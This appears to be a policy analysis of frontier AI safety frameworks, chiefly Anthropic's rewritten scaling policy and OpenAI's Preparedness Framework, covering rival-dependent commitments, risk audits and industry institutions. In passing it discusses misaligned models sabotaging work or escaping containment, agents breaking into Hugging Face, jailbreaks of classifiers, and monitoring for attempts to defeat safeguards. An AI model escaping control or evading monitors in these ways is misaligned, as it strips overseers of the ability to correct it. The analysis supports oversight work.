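The threshold covers AI that can fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic currently tests only for AI research. A model meets the threshold there if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

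Doubling means making two years' normal progress in one year. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, or 9 times the effective scale. Because each year's gain multiplies the last, a year at double speed would bring $9 \times 9 = 81$ times the effective scale, not 18.

| | Anthropic's plan for itself | What every frontier developer should be able to argue strongly |
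|---|---|---|
| **Outside attackers** | Complete ambitious security research projects, and find jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) better than bug-bounty participants do | Not even users backed by a leading state become much more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the model or stealing its weights |
| **Insiders** | Log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats from staff or models | Not even a malicious employee with full access, up to the chief executive, gets much help in causing a catastrophe |
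| **Misaligned models** | Examine models' behaviour systematically, including their inner workings, and test whether its own audits catch faults | Nobody has trained dangerous goals into the models, even by accident, or the models are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves |
| **Outside review** | Publish the findings and have at least one disinterested expert review them | No separate requirement in this row |

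Anthropic could complete its whole plan and still fall short of the recommendation, because the plan is mostly a list of work to do, while meeting the recommendation requires demonstrating results. For example, logging everything staff do would help catch a malicious insider, but it wouldn't show that the insider could do little harm.

The recommendation on theft would probably require something like RAND's security level 4, which is meant to stop standard operations by leading state hackers. That is very expensive for one company acting alone. It becomes less demanding, and can be cheaper, if every developer joins in, because developers bound by credible common rules would not have to treat one another as possible thieves.

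*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count both expected and observed acceleration.

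The call may have been late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that, by METR's calculation, figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a speedup of 1.97 times, just below the threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it. When an estimate is this close to the threshold, the rule leaves a lot to judgement, whoever applies it.

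### Goals that Anthropic grades itself

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists public goals that the company describes as "not hard commitments". The policy allows Anthropic to change these goals, but the company says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't reach it.

In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. It set a target date of 1 January 2027 and stated "moderate confidence" that it would succeed. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers from April to September.

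Anthropic chose the goal, designed the comparison and graded the result. The goal was still fairly demanding, because the date and the comparison would have made a failure hard to hide. Other goals were less demanding. One was to *launch* ambitious security projects, which Anthropic had done by April. It then replaced that goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

A company can also meet its own goal on a problem it can't solve alone. For example, Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It can write the framework alone, but the industry's pace depends on what other developers do.

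### Three promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. Two of them involve a "highly capable" model, which Anthropic defines as one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises | Will it delay its models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has such a model or soon will, and no competitor will have one soon | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
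| Competitors are careful | *All* competitors that have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall level of protection | Yes, as needed |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could add it for about the same cost or less | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

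Suppose Anthropic isn't in the lead and four rivals are each about to build a highly capable model. Three can show that they have contained the risk, but the fourth reveals nothing. Anthropic then lacks evidence that every competitor is careful, so it has not promised to delay. It only has to try to copy affordable improvements. Something like this is the most likely situation, because the leading companies are only weeks or months apart and secretive about unreleased models.

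Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. In those cases, its promises don't take effect, because each requires clear or strong evidence. A leader that pauses alone can delay frontier AI development only by the length of its lead, and Anthropic's promise to delay when it leads ends at about the point where that lead runs out.

Anthropic counts as being in the lead if it has a qualifying model or will "imminently develop" one, and if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Meeting the research threshold in November could satisfy the first part, but the second is hard to satisfy in so close a race. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

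Anthropic can still be more careful than it promised. In April it added a statement that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that in November the company held back the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

### When a rival's risk becomes part of the argument

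Anthropic may also argue that a model adds little to the risk that other companies' systems already create. If it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk across the industry, and relies partly on this marginal argument to go ahead, it has to publish four further things:

- how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits it expects from continuing
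- what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a risk report and then inform the board and the trust. If the marginal argument plays a "major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report explicitly.

These rules make the marginal argument harder to use quietly. They also require people outside management, some of whom should have no financial stake in the company, to accept responsibility for the decision. But Anthropic itself decides whether the industry's risk is high and how large a role the argument plays. A company that wanted to avoid the extra steps could rate the absolute risk as low. The trust also elects most of the board, so their two approvals are not fully independent.

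### What Anthropic promised before 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". In its current policy, Anthropic describes that commitment as a promise to make the absolute risk from its own models acceptable whether or not other developers did the same.

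The old text was a little weaker than that description. It allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent measures and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act. The original 2023 policy had a much narrower exception. It covered an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and required Anthropic to consult the authorities.

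Besides adding an exception, the 2026 rewrite changed what Anthropic must do when nobody knows what its rivals are doing. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to keep its safeguards unless it could point to a careless rival, so the policy required caution in that situation. Under version 3.4, it has to meet the strictest standards only if it can establish that it is well ahead or that its rivals are careful, which leaves the choice to Anthropic when it can establish neither.

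### How other companies bring rivals into their policies

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework. Williams and colleagues found in a brief for GovAI that at least six of the thirteen measured risk relative to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly.

| Company | Date of text | What a rival's model can change | On what condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | The safeguards it requires | The rival lacks equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk |
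| OpenAI | April 2025 | The safeguards it requires | The rival lacks comparable safeguards, and OpenAI meets several further conditions |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | How well it protects model weights | Its model is not meaningfully different from public models with weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | Whether a model counts as critical at all | The catastrophe could happen without Meta's model |
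| Microsoft | February 2025 | How dangerous it judges an ability to be | Existing tools, including open-weight models, already offer similar help |
| Amazon | February 2025 | How dangerous it judges an ability to be | Public research or tools, which might include other models, already offer similar help |

Companies revise these documents often. Google DeepMind, for example, published three versions of its document between May 2024 and September 2025. Anthropic has since replaced the clause shown in the table, and anyone relying on the other clauses should first check for newer wording.

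OpenAI attached the most conditions to lowering its safeguards in response to a rival. It must rigorously confirm that the rival has released or developed a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and judge that lowering its own would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. These conditions prevent OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it could still lower its safeguards to just above that company's level.

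Google DeepMind said that the social value of some safeguards is "significantly reduced if not broadly applied". This is reasonable for weight security, since a thief can steal a similar model from the least secure company. Google DeepMind also made the stronger claim that such measures would effectively reduce society's risk only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. But in the earlier example of a hundred attackers, one company's safeguard still prevented 12% of successful attacks when 80% of the people it refused went elsewhere. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's safety document warned that its decision to adopt its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but the company removed that line in September 2025.

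Meta considered rivals' models at an earlier stage, when deciding whether its own model was dangerous enough to count as critical. A model reached that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning the catastrophe would not happen without that model. If Meta and a rival release equally capable models, as in the first section's example of marginal risk, neither would be critical under this test, although together they account for the whole increase in risk. OpenAI would at least have had to classify its model as dangerous before arguing that a rival's model justified weaker safeguards.

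### What a company has to know before it matches a careless rival

Other industries also compare risks, but usually to keep standards up. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as existing ones. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They accept that measuring marginal risk is sensible in general. Their objection is to using a careless competitor as the baseline, because a company that does so has to establish three things:

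1. *The rival's model really has the dangerous ability.* Companies struggle to establish this even for their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it knew whether the model needed them. A rival's announcements may exaggerate what its model can do.
2. *The rival's safeguards really are weaker.* Companies keep some safeguards secret, and outsiders can't always see the effects of others, such as filtering the training data. Different methods can also give equally good protection.
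3. *Lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.* The company would have to define "meaningfully" and work out how far it could go.

A company that gets each of these right 80% of the time, independently, gets all three right only about half the time. Its errors will probably also be biased, since competition gives it a reason to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its rivals'.

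The third point is difficult even with perfect information. For misuse, the total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the rival's unguarded model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely to hold. In the example with a hundred attackers, removing the safeguard would raise the expected number of successful attacks from 4.4 to 5. The policies don't define "meaningful", so it is unclear whether this 14% increase would count.

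The argument mostly fails for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of users. It is weaker still for loss of control, where the total risk is close to the sum of the small risks from each model. If several models escaped their developers' control, they might also exchange code or strategies and become harder to stop.

Even correct judgements could weaken safety standards, suddenly or gradually. In a sudden collapse, one company drops a safeguard, which gives every company with a rival clause grounds to drop its own at about the same time. In a gradual decline, each company accepts a small increase in risk. Ten decisions that each raise total risk by 5% would together raise it by 63%, even if no single decision looked serious. A regulator tracking total risk could notice the increase, but a company that looks only at its own decisions would not.

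A company that weakens its safeguards to match a rival's also takes a legal risk. If it removes a safeguard it installed against a known danger, it could hardly tell a court that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

### Was Anthropic right to change its promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, had worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies. He defended the new version when it came out, speaking for himself. He said he had wanted these policies to push companies to prepare safeguards, to try out practices that laws could later require, and to build agreement about the dangers. He said he had never meant them to make one company pause while others carried on.

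He argues that a policy works best when its targets are ambitious but achievable. Making models resist jailbreaks for biological weapons was hard but possible, and the old policy got many departments to cooperate on it. Protecting weights and safeguards against state-backed attackers might have required a pause of years, so staff had to choose between projects unlikely to succeed and small improvements. Anthropic's early completion of the jailbreak goal modestly supports his view. But a company can meet every target it considers achievable and still have a dangerous model. The industry recommendations let readers see how far the company's plan falls short of what the company thinks safety requires.

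Karnofsky also thought the old policy distorted Anthropic's judgement. Admitting that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced a ruinous pause, so the company was under great pressure to find that it hadn't. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable decisions. In February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a research threshold, but conceded that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Nine months later, with no automatic pause at stake, it declared its new research threshold met. This is what we would expect if Karnofsky was right, but the models had also improved a great deal in between.

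Karnofsky's case against pausing alone rests on what he calls a grey zone, where a company can't show that a risk is low or convince others that it is high. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against biological weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused in this situation would look alarmist and encourage its competitors. This is a good argument against a long, automatic pause, but it applies less to a short pause for repairs, like the two-week one that OpenAI's policy helped cause in August. That pause was too short to disprove Karnofsky's prediction that no frontier company would slow down *significantly* because of such a policy.

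The policy attributes the change to a collective action problem, but Karnofsky, who helped write it, doesn't think the race fits the *prisoner's dilemma*, the standard name for a game like the two-company table in the first section. His reason is that some companies near the frontier would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. Players in a prisoner's dilemma would see the same opportunity, so his objection holds only if those companies would rather race than have everyone hold back. If so, Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors will rarely apply, and assurances that rivals will hold back won't persuade those companies to slow down.

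The angriest criticism was that Anthropic had broken its word. Critics who had discussed the policy with Anthropic's employees said that nobody had told them the promise depended on rivals, and that the policy should have said so if it did. Version 2.2 did include a clause about rivals, which partly weakens their complaint. But Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself to pause.

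Another objection is that a company with no interest in safety could adopt the new format and publish empty reports. Karnofsky concedes that the text doesn't guarantee good reports, and he relies on outsiders to compare companies and embarrass the worst. GovAI also values the transparency of the reports and the roadmap, but points out that they still depend largely on companies reporting on themselves. The November decision on automated research, for example, relied partly on forecasts, and Zinner notes that METR lists forecasts about future models among the material it couldn't share because of Anthropic's redactions.

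Under the policy, if a report on a highly capable model leaves out information that an outside researcher would need, Anthropic must give a nearly complete version to an independent reviewer, who publishes a verdict on the reasoning and the redactions. The trust must approve the reviewer. This is an improvement because readers have to trust the reviewer instead of the company, but they still can't check the evidence themselves.

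On balance, GovAI would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make promises it won't keep. But it worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. The next versions of those commitments will provide some evidence of whether this is happening, since a company that follows Anthropic's example will start publishing detailed risk reports and dated goals when it drops a promise about absolute risk.

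## How to check whether a safety document follows severity or control

A company that writes a safety document also chooses which risks go into it. It may pick the most severe risks or the ones it can handle most easily, and a reader of the finished document can't tell which, because the rejected risks don't appear. An audit therefore needs a list of risks from somewhere else. It has four steps:

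1. List the risks without using the document.
2. Rate each risk for severity, likelihood, measurability and the developer's control over it.
3. Record what the document gives each risk: a threshold, a test, a binding safeguard, a named owner.
4. Compare the ratings with the record.

### Listing and rating the risks

Good sources for the list include incident records, laws, researchers' classifications and the people a risk would affect. The entries should be about equally broad. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has separate rows for known and for novel chemical and biological weapons, so an auditor who copied that division would count the subject twice.

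Control is how much a developer can reduce its own share of a risk if no one else changes what they do. This is different from being able to measure the risk. For example, a developer could do a lot to restrain a rogue executive without knowing how likely one is to emerge.

Likelihood is often the hardest thing to rate, even for the company. According to its chief scientist, OpenAI wasn't monitoring the agents that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what they could do (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Outside raters usually know less than the company, so broad levels such as low, medium and high suit them better than percentages.

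The raters should not have read the document, because a risk with its own threshold and three pages of text looks more serious than one without. The document's definitions can also influence them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A rater who has just read that definition will probably rate a manipulated election low, since it has no obvious death toll.

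Someone other than the rater should record what the document contains, without seeing the ratings, because a reader who expects to find a safeguard can easily mistake a vague sentence for one. A safeguard counts as binding only if the company must have it in place, so "we may consider" and "as appropriate" don't qualify.

The most informative risks are severe but hard for one company to control, or less severe but easy to control. A company that follows severity will concentrate on the first group, and one that follows control will concentrate on the second. Risks that are both severe and controllable deserve attention either way, so a company's focus on them is weak evidence of its reasons.

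### Why page counts mislead

Word count is a poor guide to a safety document's priorities. OpenAI's framework uses about 150 words to explain why persuasion is not one of its tracked risks, but only 17 for its strictest instruction, which is to halt development of a model with certain dangerous abilities until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

Length can also reflect how hard a threshold is to define. Anthropic's row on automated research is the longest in its table, and the company revised the threshold in April and again in July 2026. The July revision clarified that a model does not cross the threshold if AI progress stays steady but would have been much slower without AI's help. Anthropic concedes in its list of changes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

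Some documents aren't arranged by risk. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, groups safeguards by stage: research, use inside the company, and public release. An auditor has to work out which risks each safeguard reduces before comparing anything.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents side by side

The ratings in the next table are the author's judgement, made after reading both documents. Because they are not blind, they illustrate the method but cannot replace a proper audit. High severity means a plausible path to a million deaths or to people permanently losing control of their societies. Medium means thousands of deaths or comparable harm. Likelihood covers the next ten years.

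| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Measurability | One developer's control | Anthropic's policy 3.4 | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | High | Low | Medium | Medium | Threshold, test, safeguard | Threshold, test, safeguard |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | High | Low | Low | Medium | None | None (research only) |
| Large cyberattacks | Medium | High | High | Low | None | Threshold, test, safeguard |
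| Sabotage by misaligned models | High | Medium | Low | High | Threshold, test | Safeguard, in some cases |
| Runaway AI research | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Threshold, test | Threshold, test, safeguard |
| Company insiders seizing power | High | Low | Low | High | None (a goal only) | None |
| Political manipulation | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | None | None (dropped in 2025) |
| Harm to distressed chatbot users | Medium | High | High | High | None | None |
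| Failures between companies' agents | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | None | None |
| Job losses | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | None | None |
| Gradual loss of human influence | High | Medium | Low | Low | None | None |

The last two columns leave out named owners because both companies assign responsibility for the document as a whole. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer holds that responsibility. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) notes that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers calls for more, including clear ownership of systemic risks.

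For misaligned models, Anthropic promises to describe its monitoring and the level of risk but doesn't commit to a particular safeguard. OpenAI has no threshold for misalignment itself, but it requires safeguards against misalignment once a model reaches the "High" level of hacking ability, partly because such a model might break out of the systems that contain it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the document, points out that hacking is the only category that triggers this requirement. A misaligned model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking would not trigger it.

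Giving each document one point for a threshold, one for a test and one for a binding safeguard produces these averages:

| Group of risks | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| High severity (6 risks) | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Medium severity (5) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Medium or high measurability (5) | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Low measurability (6) | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| High control (3) | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Low control (6) | 0.3 | 1.0 |

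On these ratings, both documents tend to cover severe risks and measurable ones, and measurability matters most in OpenAI's. How much control one company has over a risk isn't consistently related to whether the documents cover it. Both cover runaway AI research, which is among the hardest risks in the table for one company to reduce, but neither covers harm to distressed users, which is the easiest.

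The result for control, however, depends on a single rating. Someone could argue that a developer has high control over runaway AI research because it decides whether its own models do that research. Changing that rating to high raises OpenAI's average for high-control risks from 0.3 to 1.0 and lowers its average for low-control risks from 1.0 to 0.6, which reverses the conclusion. With only 11 risks, an auditor should use several blind raters and report any result that depends on one disputed rating.

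### The reasons companies give

Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers several fields, but for now the company tests only for automated AI research. It gives reasons based on likelihood (AI research probably suits current models' strengths), measurability (it is "more tractable to assess") and severity (automating it could quickly bring on the other threats).

This is the clearest comparison in either document, because the fields share a threshold but only one gets a test. Anthropic's own account shows that measurability influenced the choice, but not that it was the deciding factor. Anthropic kept the threshold after finding it hard to define, which it would have had little reason to do if only convenience mattered.

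OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets all five of these criteria:

- *Plausible:* there is a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm.
- *Measurable:* OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for harm.
- *Severe:* the harm could reach the scale in OpenAI's definition.
- *Net new:* nobody could cause the harm in that way, at that scale or for that cost with the tools of about 2021.
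- *Instantaneous or irremediable:* people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it.

None of the five criteria is about how far OpenAI can reduce the risk. The 2021 baseline is stricter than comparing a new model with whatever rivals already sell, because it stays fixed when someone releases a more dangerous model. But the last criterion makes it hard for slow harms such as job losses to qualify, however large they become.

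Requiring a risk to meet every criterion can also put a smaller danger ahead of a larger one. Suppose one risk has a 10% chance of killing a million people but has no good test, and another has a 1% chance of killing 10,000 and is easy to test for. The first has 100,000 expected deaths and the second has 100, but only the second can qualify if testability is a criterion.

The rule is sensible because a threshold that nobody can measure can't trigger a safeguard. OpenAI puts some of the risks that fail the criteria into "Research Categories" and promises to improve its understanding of them and its tests for them. These include nuclear and radiological weapons, because their development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". OpenAI also cites physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, which make the danger less likely as well as harder to measure.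 Measurability is therefore a good criterion for deciding which risks get a threshold now, but a poor guide to how much a risk matters.

Being on the tracked list has large practical consequences. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes what the company did in August when it could not rule out that Astra had crossed the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, monitored all use of the model as an agent, and planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. Political persuasion is not on the list, so there would have been no threshold against which to judge equally worrying evidence about it.

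Google DeepMind (2025) makes a more direct claim about priorities, describing its framework as "designed to address risks in proportion to their severity". An audit could test that claim, but only with a list of risks that Google DeepMind did not write.

### How persuasion left one OpenAI document and entered another

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, tracked persuasion. The company dropped persuasion in April 2025, saying that it did not fit the five criteria, which include the definition of severe harm, and that many of the problems "require solutions at a systemic or societal level". The second reason is about control, which is not one of the criteria.

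In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would still handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of influence operations. These measures may do more good than a test before release, because a propaganda campaign can consist of thousands of messages that each look harmless. But none of them requires OpenAI to withhold a model that proves unusually persuasive. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz criticised the new version because "key risk areas are being downgraded and excluded".

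In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference. These are the four risks the EU code requires companies to always consider, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025).

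| | Own framework (April 2025) | Legal document (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Scale of harm** | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion, from one incident |
| **Manipulation** | Excluded | Included, with no levels of risk |
| **Loss of control** | Tracks self-improvement, but related abilities are for research only | Three levels of risk, mostly "exploratory" |
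| **Nuclear weapons** | Research only | Included, with no levels of their own |

The match with the EU list is strong evidence that law changed which risks OpenAI names. The lower threshold for harm could also have contributed, but lowering it doesn't make deaths and property damage a better measure of the harm from a manipulated election.

The law changed less about how OpenAI treats manipulation. The company estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks, but not of this one. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and still prefers monitoring after release, much as it did in 2025. The new document does set levels for loss of control, so a legal requirement can lead a company to do more than list a risk. OpenAI (2026) also says that the older framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. Someone who read only the legal document might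 think manipulation ranked equally with biological weapons.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) records that Google DeepMind introduced an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. This shows that a company can set a threshold before the science is mature, so a lack of good tests doesn't fully explain the empty entry.

Anthropic has a similar gap between its own policy and its legal document, though for a different risk. Its policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. Its California compliance document covers them, with a tiered system for judging models' abilities, and the rules Anthropic (2026) proposed to lawmakers in June list offensive hacking among four categories of catastrophic risk. Anthropic therefore wants every large developer to answer to the government for a risk that its own policy sets no threshold for. That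 isn't necessarily neglect, since the company restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. But an auditor who read only the policy wouldn't see that Anthropic addresses this risk elsewhere.

### What surveys of safety documents found

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) surveyed companies' policies without scoring them and found that most cover the same few threats. Companies read one another's documents, so this overlap is weaker evidence that they identified the worst risks than it would be if they had worked independently. OpenAI, for example, acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its five criteria.

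Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' documents against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

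| Part of risk management | Median score | Score for copying the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores partly reflect how young the field is. They also warn that scoring involves judgement, that they checked whether commitments were present and not how good they were, and that a company's practice may differ from its document. Their study came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, so the 34% score is weak evidence about version 3.4.

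The scores don't directly measure whether companies follow severity or control. A company could raise its score by appointing a risk officer without changing which risks it covers. (The median score for having such an officer was zero, and Anthropic's was 75%.) But three weaknesses that Stelling and colleagues found do relate to which risks companies cover.

Most companies scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, so a danger that isn't on the standard list is unlikely to be added. Measures against loss of control were very underdeveloped, and companies mostly described research directions, which fits with that risk being hard to measure. Every company also scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Unless a company states this, outsiders can't tell whether its effort is proportionate to the danger, even for the risks it covers.

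### Which explanation fits best

*Severity* explains why many of the risks are included. Both companies have thresholds for biological weapons and runaway AI research, either of which could be catastrophic. But severity doesn't explain why neither document has a threshold for company insiders seizing power, which could do permanent harm and which the developer is well placed to prevent. *Measurability* better explains that omission, the treatment of nuclear weapons, and OpenAI's emphasis on hacking.

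*Control* explains part of the persuasion decision but fits the overall pattern poorly. If companies mainly wrote about what they could fix alone, they would write more about harm to their own users and less about the speed of AI research, which mostly depends on what the whole industry does.

If *liability* drove the choice of risks, we would also expect to see more about users in these documents, since people are already suing OpenAI over conversations with ChatGPT. Liability may influence wording more than the choice of risks. A company that breaks its own framework can face fines in California, which gives it a reason to write "as appropriate" instead of "always". *Law* has affected which risks companies name, as the manipulation case shows, but Anthropic and OpenAI chose most of their main categories before the legal requirements existed.

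Commercial interest could explain why both documents omit harms that arise when the product works as intended, such as job losses, but it doesn't explain well what they include. Both companies want AI to automate their research, yet both set a threshold that could restrict that automation, and OpenAI accepted expensive delays because of Astra's hacking ability.

The most charitable explanation for the omissions is that the companies address those risks elsewhere. Anthropic wants to keep its policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and points to its usage policy and research on social effects for other concerns. In June, OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda that covers young people's safety, deepfakes and the effects on workers. A single document that tried to cover every risk would probably be less effective at preventing a pandemic.

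Whether it is sensible to leave a risk out of a safety document depends on how the developer addresses it elsewhere. OpenAI addresses the risk to distressed ChatGPT users reasonably well, because it has changed its models for them and published measurements of the results. For workers, companies have funded research and made proposals to governments, but they have made no comparable promise about their own products. The same four questions about thresholds, tests, safeguards and owners apply to the documents that cover these omitted risks.

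Current evidence suggests that companies choose which risks to consider for their safety documents by severity, and that measurability strongly influences which of those risks get thresholds. Control seems to play a smaller part than critics might expect. Commercial interest and an honest division of labour would lead to many of the same omissions, so we can't tell the two apart from the documents alone.

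### Evidence that could separate the explanations

Seeing how a developer responds when only one factor changes would be better evidence than rereading its documents. Suppose researchers develop a reliable test for dangerous persuasion. If OpenAI then adds a threshold for it, measurability was probably the obstacle. If it doesn't, control or commercial interest becomes a more likely explanation. If it adds one only after a regulator demands it, the law was the deciding factor. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports a rewrite of OpenAI's framework, which may provide a partial test of this kind because it will show whether persuasion returns to the company's own list. Internal records of why a company added or removed a risk would also help, especially if staff wrote them before anyone asked for an explanation.

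A company's spending and staffing would show priorities that its safety document can hide. The useful figures are the number of full-time staff, the computing power and the length of any delays the company accepts for each risk. Changes in a company's spending over time are easier to interpret than differences between risks, because a cheap filter may reduce one risk more than a hundred researchers reduce another.

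Some of this evidence is public. For example, OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing needs. The monitoring looks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards, so much of that spending goes towards misaligned models, a risk with no threshold of its own in the framework. OpenAI expanded the monitoring after the Hugging Face breach, which suggests that developers can redirect effort faster in response to a bad incident than in response to a document. Anthropic's $350 million for research and fellowships related to job losses also goes to a risk that its safety policy leaves out.

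Neither figure allows a comparison across all of a company's risks. Outside assessors may get closer to one. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* in November 2026 that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Those subjects don't include budgets, but assessors working on site could ask how many staff work on each risk. A company could also publish those numbers itself, in broad bands if the exact figures would help its competitors.

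## Institutions that could bind all developers

Some risks remain even if one developer takes every precaution it can. Attackers can use a rival's model, a rival can train a misaligned model, and a developer that slows down alone can delay the frontier only until its rivals catch up. Reducing these risks requires shared information, common minimum safety standards, verification, or limits on the pace of development, and different institutions are suited to each.

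An institution must also have authority over the developers that matter, monitor what they do, punish them if necessary, and act before newer models make its rules outdated.

| What is missing | Example | Institution best placed to supply it | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared information | Warning other developers about a fault in a hacking test | An industry body, backed by a legal duty to report | Members can keep quiet unless a law makes them report |
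| A common minimum | Safeguards against weapons help at every frontier developer | National or European law | Slow to pass and to update |
| Verification | Checking a rival's claim that its risks are under control | Independent evaluators | They see only what the developer shows them |
| A limit on pace | A waiting period before a new model helps to build the next | National governments, then an agreement between them | Developers in other countries can continue |

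### Agreements within the industry

Companies can agree on rules among themselves faster than a legislature can pass a law. Askell and colleagues name five factors that make a company more likely to cooperate.

| Factor | Meaning | What could strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the others to be careful | Published inspections |
| Shared upside | Everyone gains more when all are careful | Joint safety research |
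| Low exposure | A careful company loses little if others cheat | Contracts reserved for careful companies |
| Low advantage | A cheat gains little | Fines, or customers who leave |
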